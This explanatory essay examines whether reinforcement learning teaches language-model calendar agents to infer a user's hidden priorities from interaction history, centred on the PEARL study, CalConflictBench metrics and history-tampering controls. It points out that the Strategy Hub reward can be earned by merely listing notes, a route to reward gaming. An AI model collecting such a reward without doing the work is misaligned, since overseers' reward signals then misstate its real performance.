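# Can reinforcement learning teach language-model agents to learn a user's preferences from their own interaction history?

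## What it means for an agent to learn from its own history

A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions in an environment, sees the results and acts again. Suppose one manages the calendar of a PhD student in a biology lab. A couple of times a week, people invite him to meetings that overlap, and the agent has to accept one and decline the rest. He has never told it his priorities, and it finds out which meeting he would have picked only after each conflict. A human assistant would make some mistakes in January and far fewer by the summer. Researchers disagree about what it takes for a language model to improve in the same way.

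In *PEARL*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) built year-long calendars of this kind for invented users. In one example, a student has five events that conflict on the afternoon of 3 January: a short planning meeting with the head of the lab, a calibration check on the imaging equipment, a session on a data-processing script, a reading group and a résumé workshop. The right answer is the calibration check. One clue is that two days earlier he chose a session on planning his qualifying exam over a lab status update, a brainstorming session and a reading discussion. A single past choice is weak evidence, but such choices accumulate. A *decision round* consists of one conflict, the agent's decision and the feedback on that decision.

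### The policy and the hidden preference

A language model processes text using its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. When it produces an answer, it can take into account the text in its *context window*, which is the text it can read at once. For the calendar agent, that text contains the instructions, a chart of who works for whom, the invitations now in conflict and a record of earlier rounds. The record may omit the earliest rounds, because Li and colleagues supplied at most twenty past rounds.

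The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps everything it sees, history included, to the probabilities of its possible actions. In symbols:

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ)

In round t, the agent draws its action aₜ from the probabilities that the policy π assigns given the history hₜ. The history contains the earlier conflicts, the agent's decisions, the feedback and the current conflict. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* that an algorithm for learning by trial and error is formally the same kind of mapping, from histories to action probabilities. The formula does not require the weights to change.

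The student's choices depend on his priorities, which the literature usually writes as θ. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), θ is a list of numbers showing how much a traveller cares about each feature of a flight, such as the carrier or the price. It stays the same over a series of bookings, and the agent has to infer it. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) use a version simple enough to compute by hand. Each flight's total is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the user's number for that feature, and the user takes the flight with the highest total.

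The same arithmetic works for meetings. Each has two features, how much this week's experiments depend on it and how senior the people in the room are. The calibration check scores (1, 0) and the meeting with the head of the lab scores (0, 1). A student with θ = (1, 0.5) values the check at 1 and the meeting at 0.5, so he goes to the check. With θ = (0.5, 1) he would go to the meeting. The agent sees only that he chose the check. It can conclude that his first weight is larger than his second, but not yet by how much. A later conflict, such as one between a minor experiment and a very senior visitor, would narrow that down.

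In the main studies, researchers train a model and then test it with its weights frozen, so the weights are the same at the hundredth conflict as at the first. Any improvement in its decisions over that time must come from the history, or from notes that the agent made from the history and rereads later. (The agent of Li and colleagues can keep ten such notes, of at most 350 characters each.) Updating the model's weights with each person's feedback after deployment would be a different kind of learning. Lin and colleagues call it an open problem and describe today's models as "static-after-shipping".

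### Updating, and what can pass for it

Li and colleagues write that their trained agent is "not merely exploiting longer context" but learning to "update its decision policy". Since the weights are frozen, this must mean that the probabilities π gives change as the history grows, not that π itself changes. That happens with any model that reads its history, because any added text shifts the probabilities a little.

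So the claim needs a definition that an experiment could contradict. One workable definition is that an agent *updates* on a user when its decisions improve because the evidence in the history identifies this user, and when those decisions would have been different had the evidence pointed the other way. Suppose the student had skipped the calibration check to sit with the head of the lab. An updating agent should then reverse its decision the following week and lean towards senior people, even though the new conflict and the length of the history are the same.

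An agent can make few errors without learning from its history if it follows a good fixed rule. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) note that models recommending flights often fall back on a crude rule, that everyone wants the cheapest. A better rule, such as "equipment before reading groups", might suit most students in most labs. An agent that follows it does well from the first week but never adjusts to a student who cares most about the reading group.

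The agent may also do better just because it has more to read. Twenty old invitations show a lot about how the lab runs, even if they came from someone else's calendar. The agent's own earlier answers have an effect too. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's past messages with neutral ones and found that later results changed, even when the replacements were as long as the originals. Some conversations went better and others worse. History can evidently affect a model's results for reasons that have little to do with the user.

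One way to test whether an agent learns from its own history is to give it somebody else's. *APeB* (2026) reports this test on 500 shopping sessions, with the search query and the available products held fixed. The model saw no history, the shopper's real history or a stranger's history of the same length, and useful performance depended on having the right shopper's history. This is evidence against the idea that any extra text would work as well. It doesn't quite show that the model updated on the shopper's preferences, because a stranger's history differs in subject matter as well as in taste. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Veltman and Nikolich (2026) found on a news-sorting task that category labels alone reproduced 86% of the gap in accuracy between a user's own history and a random one. They recommend testing on users who weren't in the training data, and comparing the results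 with those from histories of similar content and from a model trained without any history. In the calendar example, a further test could keep the student's old conflicts but reverse his choices.

Tsvilodub and colleagues require a model to act as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence) prescribes, and also to represent the right beliefs internally, act because of those beliefs, and compute its choice from them correctly. Some of their behavioural checks don't require examining the model's internals. For instance, shuffling the earlier rounds should not change its decision, because the order of the evidence doesn't affect the conclusion it supports. Most studies of adaptation examine only behaviour, so comparing them requires using the behavioural sense of updating.

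### Prompting, examples and rewards

The easiest way to get an agent to use its history is *prompting*, which means adding instructions to the context window without changing the weights. Li and colleagues told models to consider "historical patterns" in past decisions and, in some runs, to write out their reasoning before answering.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) does change the weights, before deployment. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the model predicts the next word from the beginning of a text, and training then adjusts the weights to make the correct word more likely. Models learn from internet text in much the same way, but in SFT somebody constructs the texts to teach a particular skill. For the calendar agent, an example might consist of a history, a new conflict and the meeting to accept.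 Someone has to decide whether the target answer should be the student's actual pick or the best guess anyone could have made from the history so far.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying example answers. A program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes SFT and reinforcement learning in a similar mathematical form. Both adjust the weights towards producing a given answer, and both multiply the adjustment by a coefficient. In SFT, the answers come from a fixed collection and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the answers come from the model itself and the coefficient depends on the score. If the coefficient is negative, training makes the answer less probable.

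The score for one round is the *reward*, for example 1 for the right meeting and 0 for a wrong one. Over a series of rounds the rewards add up to a *return*, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the agent guesses wrong in round 1. In round 2 it reads what the student did instead, writes itself a note ("hands-on lab work before discussion"), and chooses correctly in that round and the next two. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.44. The note gets a credit of 1 if we count only the reward from round 2, but 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 if we count the return from round 2 onwards. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. A *multi-step reward* is a training signal that credits an action with later results as well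 as its own.

In some tasks, an agent's choices affect what it can learn later. In a maze, for example, an agent that never tries the left-hand corridor never learns where it leads. In the calendar task, however, the record shows the student's own decision whatever the agent accepted, and the flight task of Qiu and colleagues also reveals the right answer after every round. Even a reward for single decisions could therefore teach an agent to read its history properly in these tasks, provided that history is available to it. A multi-step reward can also give the agent credit for writing good notes.

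*DeepSeekMath* also introduced the method that most of the language-model studies use, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). Earlier methods trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops it, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the calendar agent works through the same ten conflicts of the same student four times, and the reward is the number of right decisions:

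| Attempt | Right decisions | Minus the average (6) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +3 | +1.34 |
| B | 7 | +1 | +0.45 |
| C | 5 | −1 | −0.45 |
| D | 3 | −3 | −1.34 |

The squared differences are 9, 1, 1 and 9. Their mean is 5, so the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24, and 3 divided by 2.24 is 1.34. Training then makes the actions in A and B more probable and those in C and D less probable. If all four attempts had scored 6, there would be nothing to learn from them. The calculation varies between studies. Lin and colleagues skip the division, while Li and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each round.

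Attempt A may have scored 9 because the agent had worked out the student's priorities by the third conflict, or because it began with a rule of thumb that happens to fit him. GRPO can't distinguish these explanations and strengthens either behavior. Training on a single student won't separate them, but training on many students with conflicting priorities will, because no fixed rule will suit them all.

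This is the idea behind *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy over many tasks and rewards it for improving within each new one. Its modern form dates from two papers published in November 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, on randomly drawn problems. The network kept its state through several attempts at one problem and lost it when the next problem began, and training maximised the total reward over all the attempts. They argued that as long as different problems call for different strategies, the network has to act on its belief about which problem it faces. On a row of five slot machines with unknown odds, it won an average of 6.7 times in ten pulls, against 5.0 for random play and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classic near-optimal method. With fifty machines and 500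 pulls, it won less than the Gittins index, 438.9 times against 463.7. The same kind of network matched the index when they trained it by supervised learning to copy the index's choices, an early instance of the current dispute over whether to train on rewards or examples. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) froze the weights after training and found that their network still learned new slot-machine problems. Its performance dropped to chance when they removed the previous reward from its input, which is good evidence that it was learning from its history.

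Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, 2025) and Lin and colleagues applied the method to language models. The text in the context window takes the place of the recurrent network's internal state. Jiang and colleagues observe that agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, one attempt at a time, often end up with a fixed policy.

Researchers have taken three positions on how to get an agent to update on its user. Li and colleagues hold that this requires reinforcement learning with rewards over a whole series of decisions, and that imitating example answers mostly yields better fixed habits. Work by Qiu and colleagues supports the view that supervised fine-tuning is enough if the examples show a good guesser revising its guesses, not just the correct answers. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) represents the view that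 the model making the decisions can stay unchanged if it keeps written notes on the user's preferences and reads them before the next session.

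## How adaptation over a series of decisions is measured

Comparing these positions requires a task with hidden preferences, known right answers, and enough rounds for an agent to improve. Li and colleagues built such a task, CalConflictBench, which includes the biology student's calendar.

### Building the calendars

Li and colleagues interviewed lab heads, PhD students, executives and engineers, and studied anonymized real calendars. They used this material to write a template for each role, with its regular meetings, its priority principles and the usual reasons for missing something. Each principle is hidden from the agent and has a weight and a trigger, which is a rule for deciding whether the principle applies to an event. Sensitivity to deadlines, for example, might have a large weight and apply to any meeting about work due that day.

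A script fills 52 weeks with regular meetings that don't overlap, and a generator then adds conflicts that each have exactly one right answer. For each conflict, the generator picks a regular meeting and labels it as one the user accepts or declines. If he accepts it, the generator adds events at the same time that look plausible but matter less under the principles, such as a few informal chats during the lab head's weekly group meeting. If he declines it, the generator adds one event that a strong principle favours, such as a sponsor's call about a deadline, and some others that matter less than that call.

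Two human annotators review each conflict separately, and a third settles their disagreements. They check that the events suit the role, that the attendees match the organisation chart and that the principles justify the answer, and they can correct the answer or discard the conflict. The right answers therefore come from invented principles rather than real people's choices. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions also depend on tiredness or mood, which a calendar doesn't record.

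Because the principles belong to the role, two PhD students in the same lab presumably have similar priorities. The agent also sees everyone's role and responsibilities, so it could do well by knowing what PhD students generally care about, without learning anything from a particular student's history.

Three parameters set the difficulty. N is the number of decision rounds, M is the number of events in each conflict, and W is the number of past rounds that the agent can see. In the main test, N is 104, M is 5 and W is 20. There are ten simulated users from two organisations, which makes 1,040 decisions. (Li and colleagues describe this as one round per week, but 104 rounds in 52 weeks makes two.)

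The student, James Carter, has five events on 3 January that all begin between 14:30 and 14:38. The calibration check takes eight minutes and involves one postdoc, while the planning meeting takes fifteen minutes and involves the head of the lab and both postdocs. The agent also gets a chart of all 18 people in the lab, a description of the student's duties and the record of his choice two days earlier. In the correct ranking, the calibration check comes first, followed in order by the data-processing script, the planning meeting, the reading group and the résumé workshop.

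The example gives reasons for choosing the calibration check. Missing it could spoil the coming experiments. Fixing the script would remove an obstacle for the lab but can wait a little longer, a short written update can replace the planning meeting, and the last two events are easy to move. Only one of the listed reasons is based on the student's past choices, and a sensible newcomer to the lab might well have picked the calibration check without it. A right answer here is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned anything about James Carter. A change in its decisions over the year would be better evidence.

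### Scoring one decision and a whole year

*Decision accuracy* is 1 if the agent accepts the right event and 0 if it doesn't. An answer in an invalid format counts as wrong. The agent also ranks the events, and *optimal rank distance* (ORD) gives partial credit for the ranking when there are at least three events:

ORD = 1 − p / (M − 1)

p is the position of the right event in the agent's ranking, counting from 0. Despite the name, a higher ORD is better. If the agent puts the planning meeting first, the script second and the calibration check, which is the right event, third, then p is 2 and ORD is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, while decision accuracy is 0. Random rankings also average 0.5. The order of the other four events doesn't affect ORD, so an agent that puts the calibration check first and the résumé workshop second still scores 1.

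Two further measures cover the whole series:

Average error rate = number of wrong decisions / N

Error reduction rate = (E₁ − E₄) / E₁

E₁ and E₄ are the error rates in the first and last quarters of the series, which contain 26 decisions each when N is 104. An error reduction rate of 0.5 means that errors halved, 0 means no change, and a negative number means that the agent got worse. Here are the errors of five invented agents:

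| Agent | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Average error rate | Error reduction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Improving | 14 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Weak | 20 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Strong | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Relapsing | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.19 | 0 |

The steady agent and the improving agent both make 32 errors. The student could use either this year, but he would be much better off keeping the improving agent for next year.

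The weak agent's errors fall from 20 in the first quarter to 15 in the last, and the strong agent's fall from 6 to 1. Both make five fewer errors, but the error reduction rate is 0.25 for the weak agent and 0.83 for the strong agent because it divides the reduction by the number of first-quarter errors. The strong agent's rate is also more sensitive to a single error, since one more in the last quarter would lower it to 0.67 but would lower the weak agent's only to 0.20. The rate is undefined for an agent that makes no errors in the first quarter.

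An agent that learns something early in a series and later loses it has an error reduction rate of 0. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) tested agents with several kinds of memory on series of coding and engineering problems. Most kinds raised average accuracy, but steady improvement was rare, and many agents declined after a strong start. It is therefore safer to look at how the error rate changes over the whole series than to rely on a single number.

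Li and colleagues report the error rate over all rounds up to a given point, so the curve can understate how much an agent has recently improved. For the improving agent, this running average would be 0.54, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.31 at the end of the four quarters, although its error rate within the last quarter is only 0.12.

The error reduction rate can also differ from zero by chance. Suppose an agent never learns and is wrong 40% of the time, roughly the error rate of many untrained models on this benchmark. If its errors are independent, it makes 10.4 errors per quarter on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Its error reduction rate then has a standard deviation of about 0.34 for one user and 0.11 for an average over ten users. An average rate between −0.2 and 0.2 is therefore compatible with no learning, and every untrained model that Li and colleagues tested falls in that range.

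The sign of the average rate can depend on how it is calculated. Suppose an agent goes from 10 errors to 5 with one user and from 2 to 4 with another. The rates are 0.5 and −1, which average −0.25. If we pool the errors first, they fall from 12 to 9, and the rate is +0.25. Li and colleagues define the rate for each user and then average.

An agent could also make fewer errors just by getting better at following the required answer format. Formatting can affect accuracy considerably. Romanova and colleagues found in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* that a careless program for reading answers lowered one system's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and left another's unchanged. Reporting the share of valid answers alongside the error rate would reveal any improvement in formatting.

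### Why the window has a fixed size

In round t, the agent sees the t − 1 past rounds, up to a fixed limit of W. With W = 20, it sees none in round 1 and 20 in round 21. The visible history then stays at 20 rounds for most of the year, so a longer history can't explain any further fall in the agent's error rate.

An agent with frozen weights and no notes can use only the last 20 rounds. It has no more evidence at round 100 than at round 30, so its error rate should level off, apart from chance and changes in the difficulty of the conflicts. To keep improving, an agent needs some way to retain information from older rounds, such as written notes.

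The error reduction rate doesn't make full use of this design. Its first quarter covers rounds 1 to 26, when the agent sees only about 12 past rounds on average, against 20 in the last quarter. Part of the measured reduction could come from that difference. Comparing the second quarter with the last would avoid the problem, since the agent sees 20 past rounds throughout both. For the improving agent in the table, this gives (9 − 3)/9 = 0.67 instead of 0.79. A smaller window would also reduce the difference. With W = 5, the agent sees 4.4 past rounds on average in the first quarter and 5 in the last.

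The argument rules out a longer record of past rounds but not more text overall, because ten notes of 350 characters can add 3,500 characters to what the agent reads. It also requires the limit to apply to everything the agent sees about the past. Li and colleagues mention a "calendar state" that summarises earlier events and decisions, and an unlimited summary would undermine the argument. The limit probably covers this summary too, because their published prompt has only one slot for history and they write that they tested histories of at most 20 past events.

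### Regret, ideal guessers and agents without memory

Lin and colleagues work with games that an agent attempts several times, such as finding the way through the same maze. They define *in-context regret* as the gap between the agent's total result and the best total possible:

Regret after T attempts = T × J\* − E[G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T]

G₁ is the result of the first attempt, J\* is the average result per attempt of the best policy for this particular task, and E stands for the expected value. If reaching the exit counts as 1, J\* is 1, because someone who knew the maze would always reach it. An agent whose chances of success are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in three attempts has a regret of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and so does an agent whose chance is 0.5 every time. Total regret, like the average error rate, doesn't show which agent is learning, so we have to look at how regret grows. The first agent's regret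 goes up by 0.8, then 0.5, then 0.2, while the second's goes up by 0.5 each time. Lin and colleagues therefore look for regret that grows slowly, and in their experiments they report the success rate of each attempt. They stop at three attempts because their model's context window holds only about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

On a calendar, an agent that knew the student's priorities would get every conflict right, so regret is the number of errors. Regret is more useful in games like blackjack, where even the best player often loses, because J\* is lower there and bad luck doesn't look like a failure to learn. But J\* is the expected score of a player who already knows the task. Even a perfect learner has to explore the maze first, so its regret is above zero, and the formula doesn't measure how much of an agent's regret was avoidable.

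Qiu and colleagues use an ideal Bayesian assistant to measure how well an agent could predict a traveller's choice of flight. The assistant starts by treating 624 possible travellers as equally likely. After each choice, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the travellers who would have made that choice. On new flights it is right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The remaining 19% of errors come from uncertainty that no agent could remove with the same evidence and starting assumptions. CalConflictBench has no ideal assistant to compare against, so we can't tell how many of an agent's errors there an ideal assistant would also have made.

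Qiu and colleagues also test each agent on 100 new sets of flights after every round. This is a much more precise measure than one decision per round, and the agent can't learn from the test because it isn't told the answers.

Tsvilodub and colleagues measure two kinds of accuracy. *Oracle accuracy* is the share of recommendations that match the user's actual choice, and *Bayes accuracy* is the share that match an ideal assistant's recommendation. Suppose the calendar so far suggests that the student prefers experiments to seminars, but this week he goes to a seminar. Oracle accuracy rewards an agent that guessed the seminar by luck, while Bayes accuracy rewards one that reasonably recommended the experiment. Bayes accuracy is therefore the better measure of whether an agent draws the right conclusion from its evidence.

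Measuring agreement with an ideal assistant requires a full list of possible users and an exact rule for how each one chooses, which nobody has for real people. The result also depends on the ideal assistant's starting assumptions. An agent whose choices reflect most real travellers' dislike of long flights would disagree with an ideal assistant that starts with every taste equally likely, and the agent might be right more often about real travellers. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) found a similar problem when the reference was human behaviour. Access to past rounds brought models' decisions in psychological tasks closer to those of humans, but a closer match didn't always mean better performance.

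Mehri and colleagues use a simpler reference for their tutoring agent, the same agent without its memory. For each session i they compute:

Δᵢ = result with memory in session i − result without memory in session i

Suppose success with memory rises from 40% in the first session to 55% in the twentieth, while success without memory rises from 40% to 50%. Ten of the fifteen points would then have been gained without memory, perhaps because the later problems were easier. An error reduction rate would count all fifteen as learning. If Δᵢ grows over the sessions, the memory is becoming more useful, but this could be because it contains advice that suits most users, such as to explain things step by step.

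### Controls that change the history

The most direct way to find out whether an agent uses this user's evidence is to tamper with the evidence. Four tests do this, shown here for the student's calendar:

| Change | What an updating agent should do | What else could explain that result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the history | Make more errors, as it did in the first week | Any extra text helps |
| Swap in another user's history | Make more errors | The other history covers different subjects |
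| Shuffle the order of past rounds | Decide as before | The agent ignores its history |
| Reverse the preferences midway | Make many errors, then recover | Very little, if the reversal is unannounced |

The simplest way to measure adaptation is to remove the history. *mini-psych-agent* ran the same tasks with the same random seeds, with and without past rounds. Over 17 tasks with a known best action, history raised the share of best actions by an average of 7.5 percentage points, and it helped in 14 of them. But removal can exaggerate the benefit if the model trained with a history and loses it only in the test. Romanova and colleagues measured a gain of 4.8 points this way on their news-sorting task, but a gain of only 2.3 points when they compared against a second model that had trained without any history.

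Swapping in another user's history has a similar problem, because the wrong history can lower a model's score and so exaggerate the benefit of the right one. In the shopping test of *APeB*, GPT-5.2 chose the product a shopper bought over one they passed up in 70.8% of comparisons without any history, 68.1% with a stranger's history and 83.1% with the shopper's own. The harm was much larger in the news task, where a random user's history put the model 7.9 points below the one trained without history. That accounts for most of the 10.1-point gap between a user's own history and a random user's.

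Shuffling the order of the history is a check for agents that have already passed the other tests, since an agent that ignores its history will pass it easily. Tsvilodub and colleagues reordered the first four of five rounds, and the accuracy of their two trained models didn't change significantly. *APeB* also reports a test with "shuffled" histories, but there the term seems to mean giving histories to the wrong shoppers. In that test, DeepSeek-R1 ranked the purchased product first in 21.9% of cases, compared with 24.2% without shuffling.

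Reversing the preferences partway through is the hardest test to pass by accident, because the earlier evidence then supports the wrong choice. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) switched the rules of a learning task without warning. Accuracy fell to almost zero for both people and language models, as expected if they had learned the old rules. In some sessions they recovered after a single error, and in others they relearned the answers gradually. A reversal can also show that a model barely adapts. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to reproduce human choices in psychology experiments, on a choice between two slot machines that swapped their odds at trial 50. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly away from the machine that had been better, and in some runs it did not shift at all.

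Preference reversals are rare in tests with simulated users. *AcCoRD* (2026) lists seven interactive benchmarks that keep the user's preferences fixed within an episode, and introduces one in which they can change. CalConflictBench keeps the user's preferences fixed all year. If the student's priorities changed in June, an agent with fixed habits that happened to suit the old priorities would start making errors and keep making them. An agent that relied on the last 20 rounds should recover within about ten weeks, as the old choices drop out of its window. An agent with written notes would also have to revise them, or it could keep following the old priorities even after the old choices had left its window.

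## The case for rewarding a series of decisions: the PEARL study

An agent that has only a record of past rounds must work out the student's priorities again at every conflict, because the record contains evidence about the student but not the agent's earlier conclusions. Li and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to learning over a long series. They argue that as the record grows, agents must "repeatedly rediscover the same preference cues" in a long and noisy transcript. The agent's inferences also stay implicit, which makes them hard to reuse or correct. Li and colleagues propose to separate inferring the user's preferences from acting on them. The agent writes down what it believes about the student in a few sentences, then applies those sentences to each new conflict.

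The agent still has to learn to write useful notes. According to Li and colleagues, imitating example answers improves a model's fixed rules of thumb but handles credit assignment over a long series poorly. Suppose a training example contains the student's seventh conflict, the rounds before it and the meeting he chose. SFT makes that answer more probable, but it doesn't teach the agent what to write down afterwards. A note that would have prevented an error in the twelfth conflict gets no credit, because the twelfth conflict is a separate example. Somebody could add example notes to the training data, but they would first have to know what a good note looks like. Reinforcement learning doesn't require that knowledge, because the agent tries different notes and training strengthens the ones that are followed by better decisions.

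Since the record always shows the student's real choice, the agent only has to keep that evidence in a form it can use later. PEARL, the training method the paper is named after, gives the agent a place to keep notes on the evidence and rewards it over a series of decisions.

### One round with the Strategy Hub

The agent keeps its notes in the *Strategy Hub*, a list of at most ten short texts called strategies. It can *list* the current strategies or *update* them, and each action takes one turn. A round has a limited number of turns and ends as soon as the agent decides which meeting to accept. The agent is instructed to list the strategies first, compare them with the record, and update the list before answering if it is empty or unhelpful.

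The agent might handle the conflict of 3 January as follows, using invented notes. It lists the strategies and finds none. It reads in the record that the student put planning his qualifying exam ahead of several routine meetings, so it updates the hub with the strategy "His own thesis milestones come before routine meetings". It then ranks the five events, briefly explains the ranking and accepts the script session, since analysing data is part of his thesis work. This choice is wrong, because the student goes to the calibration check instead.

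When the next conflict arrives, the record includes the student's actual choice from the previous round. The agent lists its strategies again, finds the one about milestones, and can replace it with a better one, such as "Anything that protects an experiment comes first, then thesis milestones, then meetings".

During training, the agent saw only the last five rounds, so by round 15 it could use a lesson from the first nine only if it had written that lesson in the hub. It wouldn't have this reason to write things down if it could always see the whole record.

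### Four rewards and a schedule

Li and colleagues score every round in four ways and add up the scores, each multiplied by a weight:

| Reward | What earns it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 for a valid answer | λ_f, fixed |
| Decision | 1 for accepting the right event | λ_a, fixed |
| Ranking | The optimal rank distance (ORD) for the round, from 0 to 1 | λ_r = 0.5 × t/N |
| Hub use | 1 for at least one valid use of the hub | λ_i = 0.5 × (1 − t/N) |

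The format reward discourages answers that the program can't parse. The ranking reward helps when the decision reward gives no learning signal. If every attempt at a conflict picks a wrong meeting, all the decision rewards are 0, but an attempt that ranked the right meeting second still scores higher than one that ranked it last.

In the weights, t is the round number and N is the number of rounds in the series. As t rises, weight shifts from hub use to ranking. Li and colleagues call this a curriculum. The word usually means giving a model harder tasks as training goes on, but here the weights change within each series and reset for the next one. The researchers reason that the agent knows almost nothing about a new user in the first few rounds, so picking the right meeting is largely luck, and the most useful thing it can do is collect and record evidence. Later it should know enough for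 its decisions to be a fair test.

The PEARL study doesn't report the two fixed weights, so this calculation uses assumed weights of 0.5 for format and 1 for the decision. It compares two attempts in a series of 20 rounds with five events per conflict. The careful attempt uses the hub but accepts the wrong event and ranks the right one second, for a ranking reward of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The lucky attempt ignores the hub and gets everything right by chance.

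| | Round 2 | Round 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on ranking | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Weight on hub use | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Careful attempt | 0.5 + 0 + 0.0375 + 0.45 = 0.9875 | 0.5 + 0 + 0.3375 + 0.05 = 0.8875 |
| Lucky attempt | 0.5 + 1 + 0.05 + 0 = 1.55 | 0.5 + 1 + 0.45 + 0 = 1.95 |

The lucky attempt gets a higher reward in both rounds, but its lead grows from about 0.56 in round 2 to 1.06 in round 18. With these weights, ignoring the hub lowers the reward almost half as much as a wrong decision does in round 2, and hardly at all in round 18. The two changing weights always add up to 0.5, so a perfect round gets a reward of 2 at any point in the series.

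The agent earns the hub reward just by listing the strategies, even if all ten are useless. The reward can therefore teach the agent to open the hub, but not what to write there. The agent can learn what to write only from the decisions that follow, in the same round or in later ones.

### Credit for later rounds

To let later decisions count, Li and colleagues credit each round with its *return-to-go*, the return counted from that round onwards:

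Gₜ = r̃ₜ + γr̃ₜ₊₁ + γ²r̃ₜ₊₂ + … + γᴺ⁻ᵗr̃_N

Here r̃ₜ is the return-to-go, the weighted total for round t. GRPO compares it with the return-to-go at the same round in the other attempts. The table shows the last three rounds of a series for four attempts, with γ = 0.9, and counts only the decision reward for simplicity.

| Attempt | Round 18 | Round 19 | Round 20 | Return-to-go at round 18 | Advantage at round 18 |
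|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | 2.71 | +1.37 |
| B | wrong | right | right | 1.71 | +0.36 |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | 1.00 | −0.36 |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | −1.37 |

If only the reward for round 18 counted, A and C would each have an advantage of +1, and B and D would each have −1. The return-to-go instead ranks B above C. B may have written a note in round 18 that helped more than its wrong decision hurt, which would justify reinforcing the round as a whole. But because the formula gives the whole round one advantage, training reinforces B's wrong decision along with the note. It also makes C's correct decision less probable, although the errors in rounds 19 and 20 may be unrelated to that decision. Such mistakes should average out over many series, but they slow learning.

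γ determines how much later rewards count in training. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten rounds later counts for about a third of its value. With γ = 0.5, it counts for about a thousandth, and with γ = 0, each round is credited only with its own reward. Li and colleagues don't report the value they used, which is surprising because the study's main claim is about long horizons.

The advantages have to be calculated separately for each round because the number of rounds left keeps shrinking. If an agent earns 1.5 in each of 20 rounds and γ is 1, its return-to-go is 30 in round 1 and 1.5 in round 20. Comparing these returns with a single average for the whole series would make nearly all the agent's early actions look good and nearly all its late ones look bad. Li and colleagues also argue for separate calculations because later rewards are larger and more direct, so later rounds could dominate the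 training, and because early returns are noisier while the agent doesn't yet know the user. Dividing by the standard deviation at each round puts all the rounds on the same scale.

Even at the same round, however, the agent's situation differs between attempts, because it has written different notes in each. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory-R2* that this makes the comparison unfair, because GRPO assumes that all the attempts face the same situation. For example, in one attempt the agent might reach round 10 with excellent notes, leave them alone and get most of the remaining conflicts right. In another, it might arrive with misleading notes and repair half of them, but still make several errors. The repair would get the lower advantage even though it was the better action.

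Yan and colleagues work with conversations that span many sessions, and they score an agent's memory by how well a fixed model can answer questions from it. They pick some sessions at random, restore the memory that one attempt had just before each session, run the session several times from that point, and compare these runs only with each other. They also compare whole series, because a score taken right after a session can't show whether the agent will later overwrite something useful.

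The unfairness probably causes mainly noise rather than a consistent error. An attempt that inherits good notes tends to get a high advantage whichever action it takes next, so over many attempts the inheritance favours no particular action. But PEARL compares only eight attempts at a time, so the noise could be considerable. Li and colleagues have no equivalent of the restored memory.

The software also may not have done what the formula describes. Li and colleagues trained the agent with rLLM, a framework for reinforcement learning on language-model agents, and list its "per-step" mode among their settings. According to *RL Algorithms for Agents*, a page of rLLM's documentation, this mode gives each step its own reward and compares steps at the same position across attempts. The page doesn't mention adding the rewards of later steps. Li and colleagues may well have computed the return-to-go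 themselves and supplied it as the reward for each step. If they didn't, each round received only its own reward, and the study didn't test multi-step rewards.

A step in rLLM is one prompt and one response, whereas a round in PEARL can take several steps. If one attempt lists its strategies, updates them and decides, while another skips the update, the third step is the round 1 decision in the first attempt but the start of round 2 in the second. Grouping by step would compare these two steps. The formulas of Li and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping by round, but confirming that the training followed them again requires the code.

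### Training and results

Li and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, without SFT beforehand. They created four organisations with ten users each and pooled the users' calendars. They then split the data at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation, so some validation users may also have appeared in the training data. Each series came from a single user so that notes about one person couldn't influence decisions for another.

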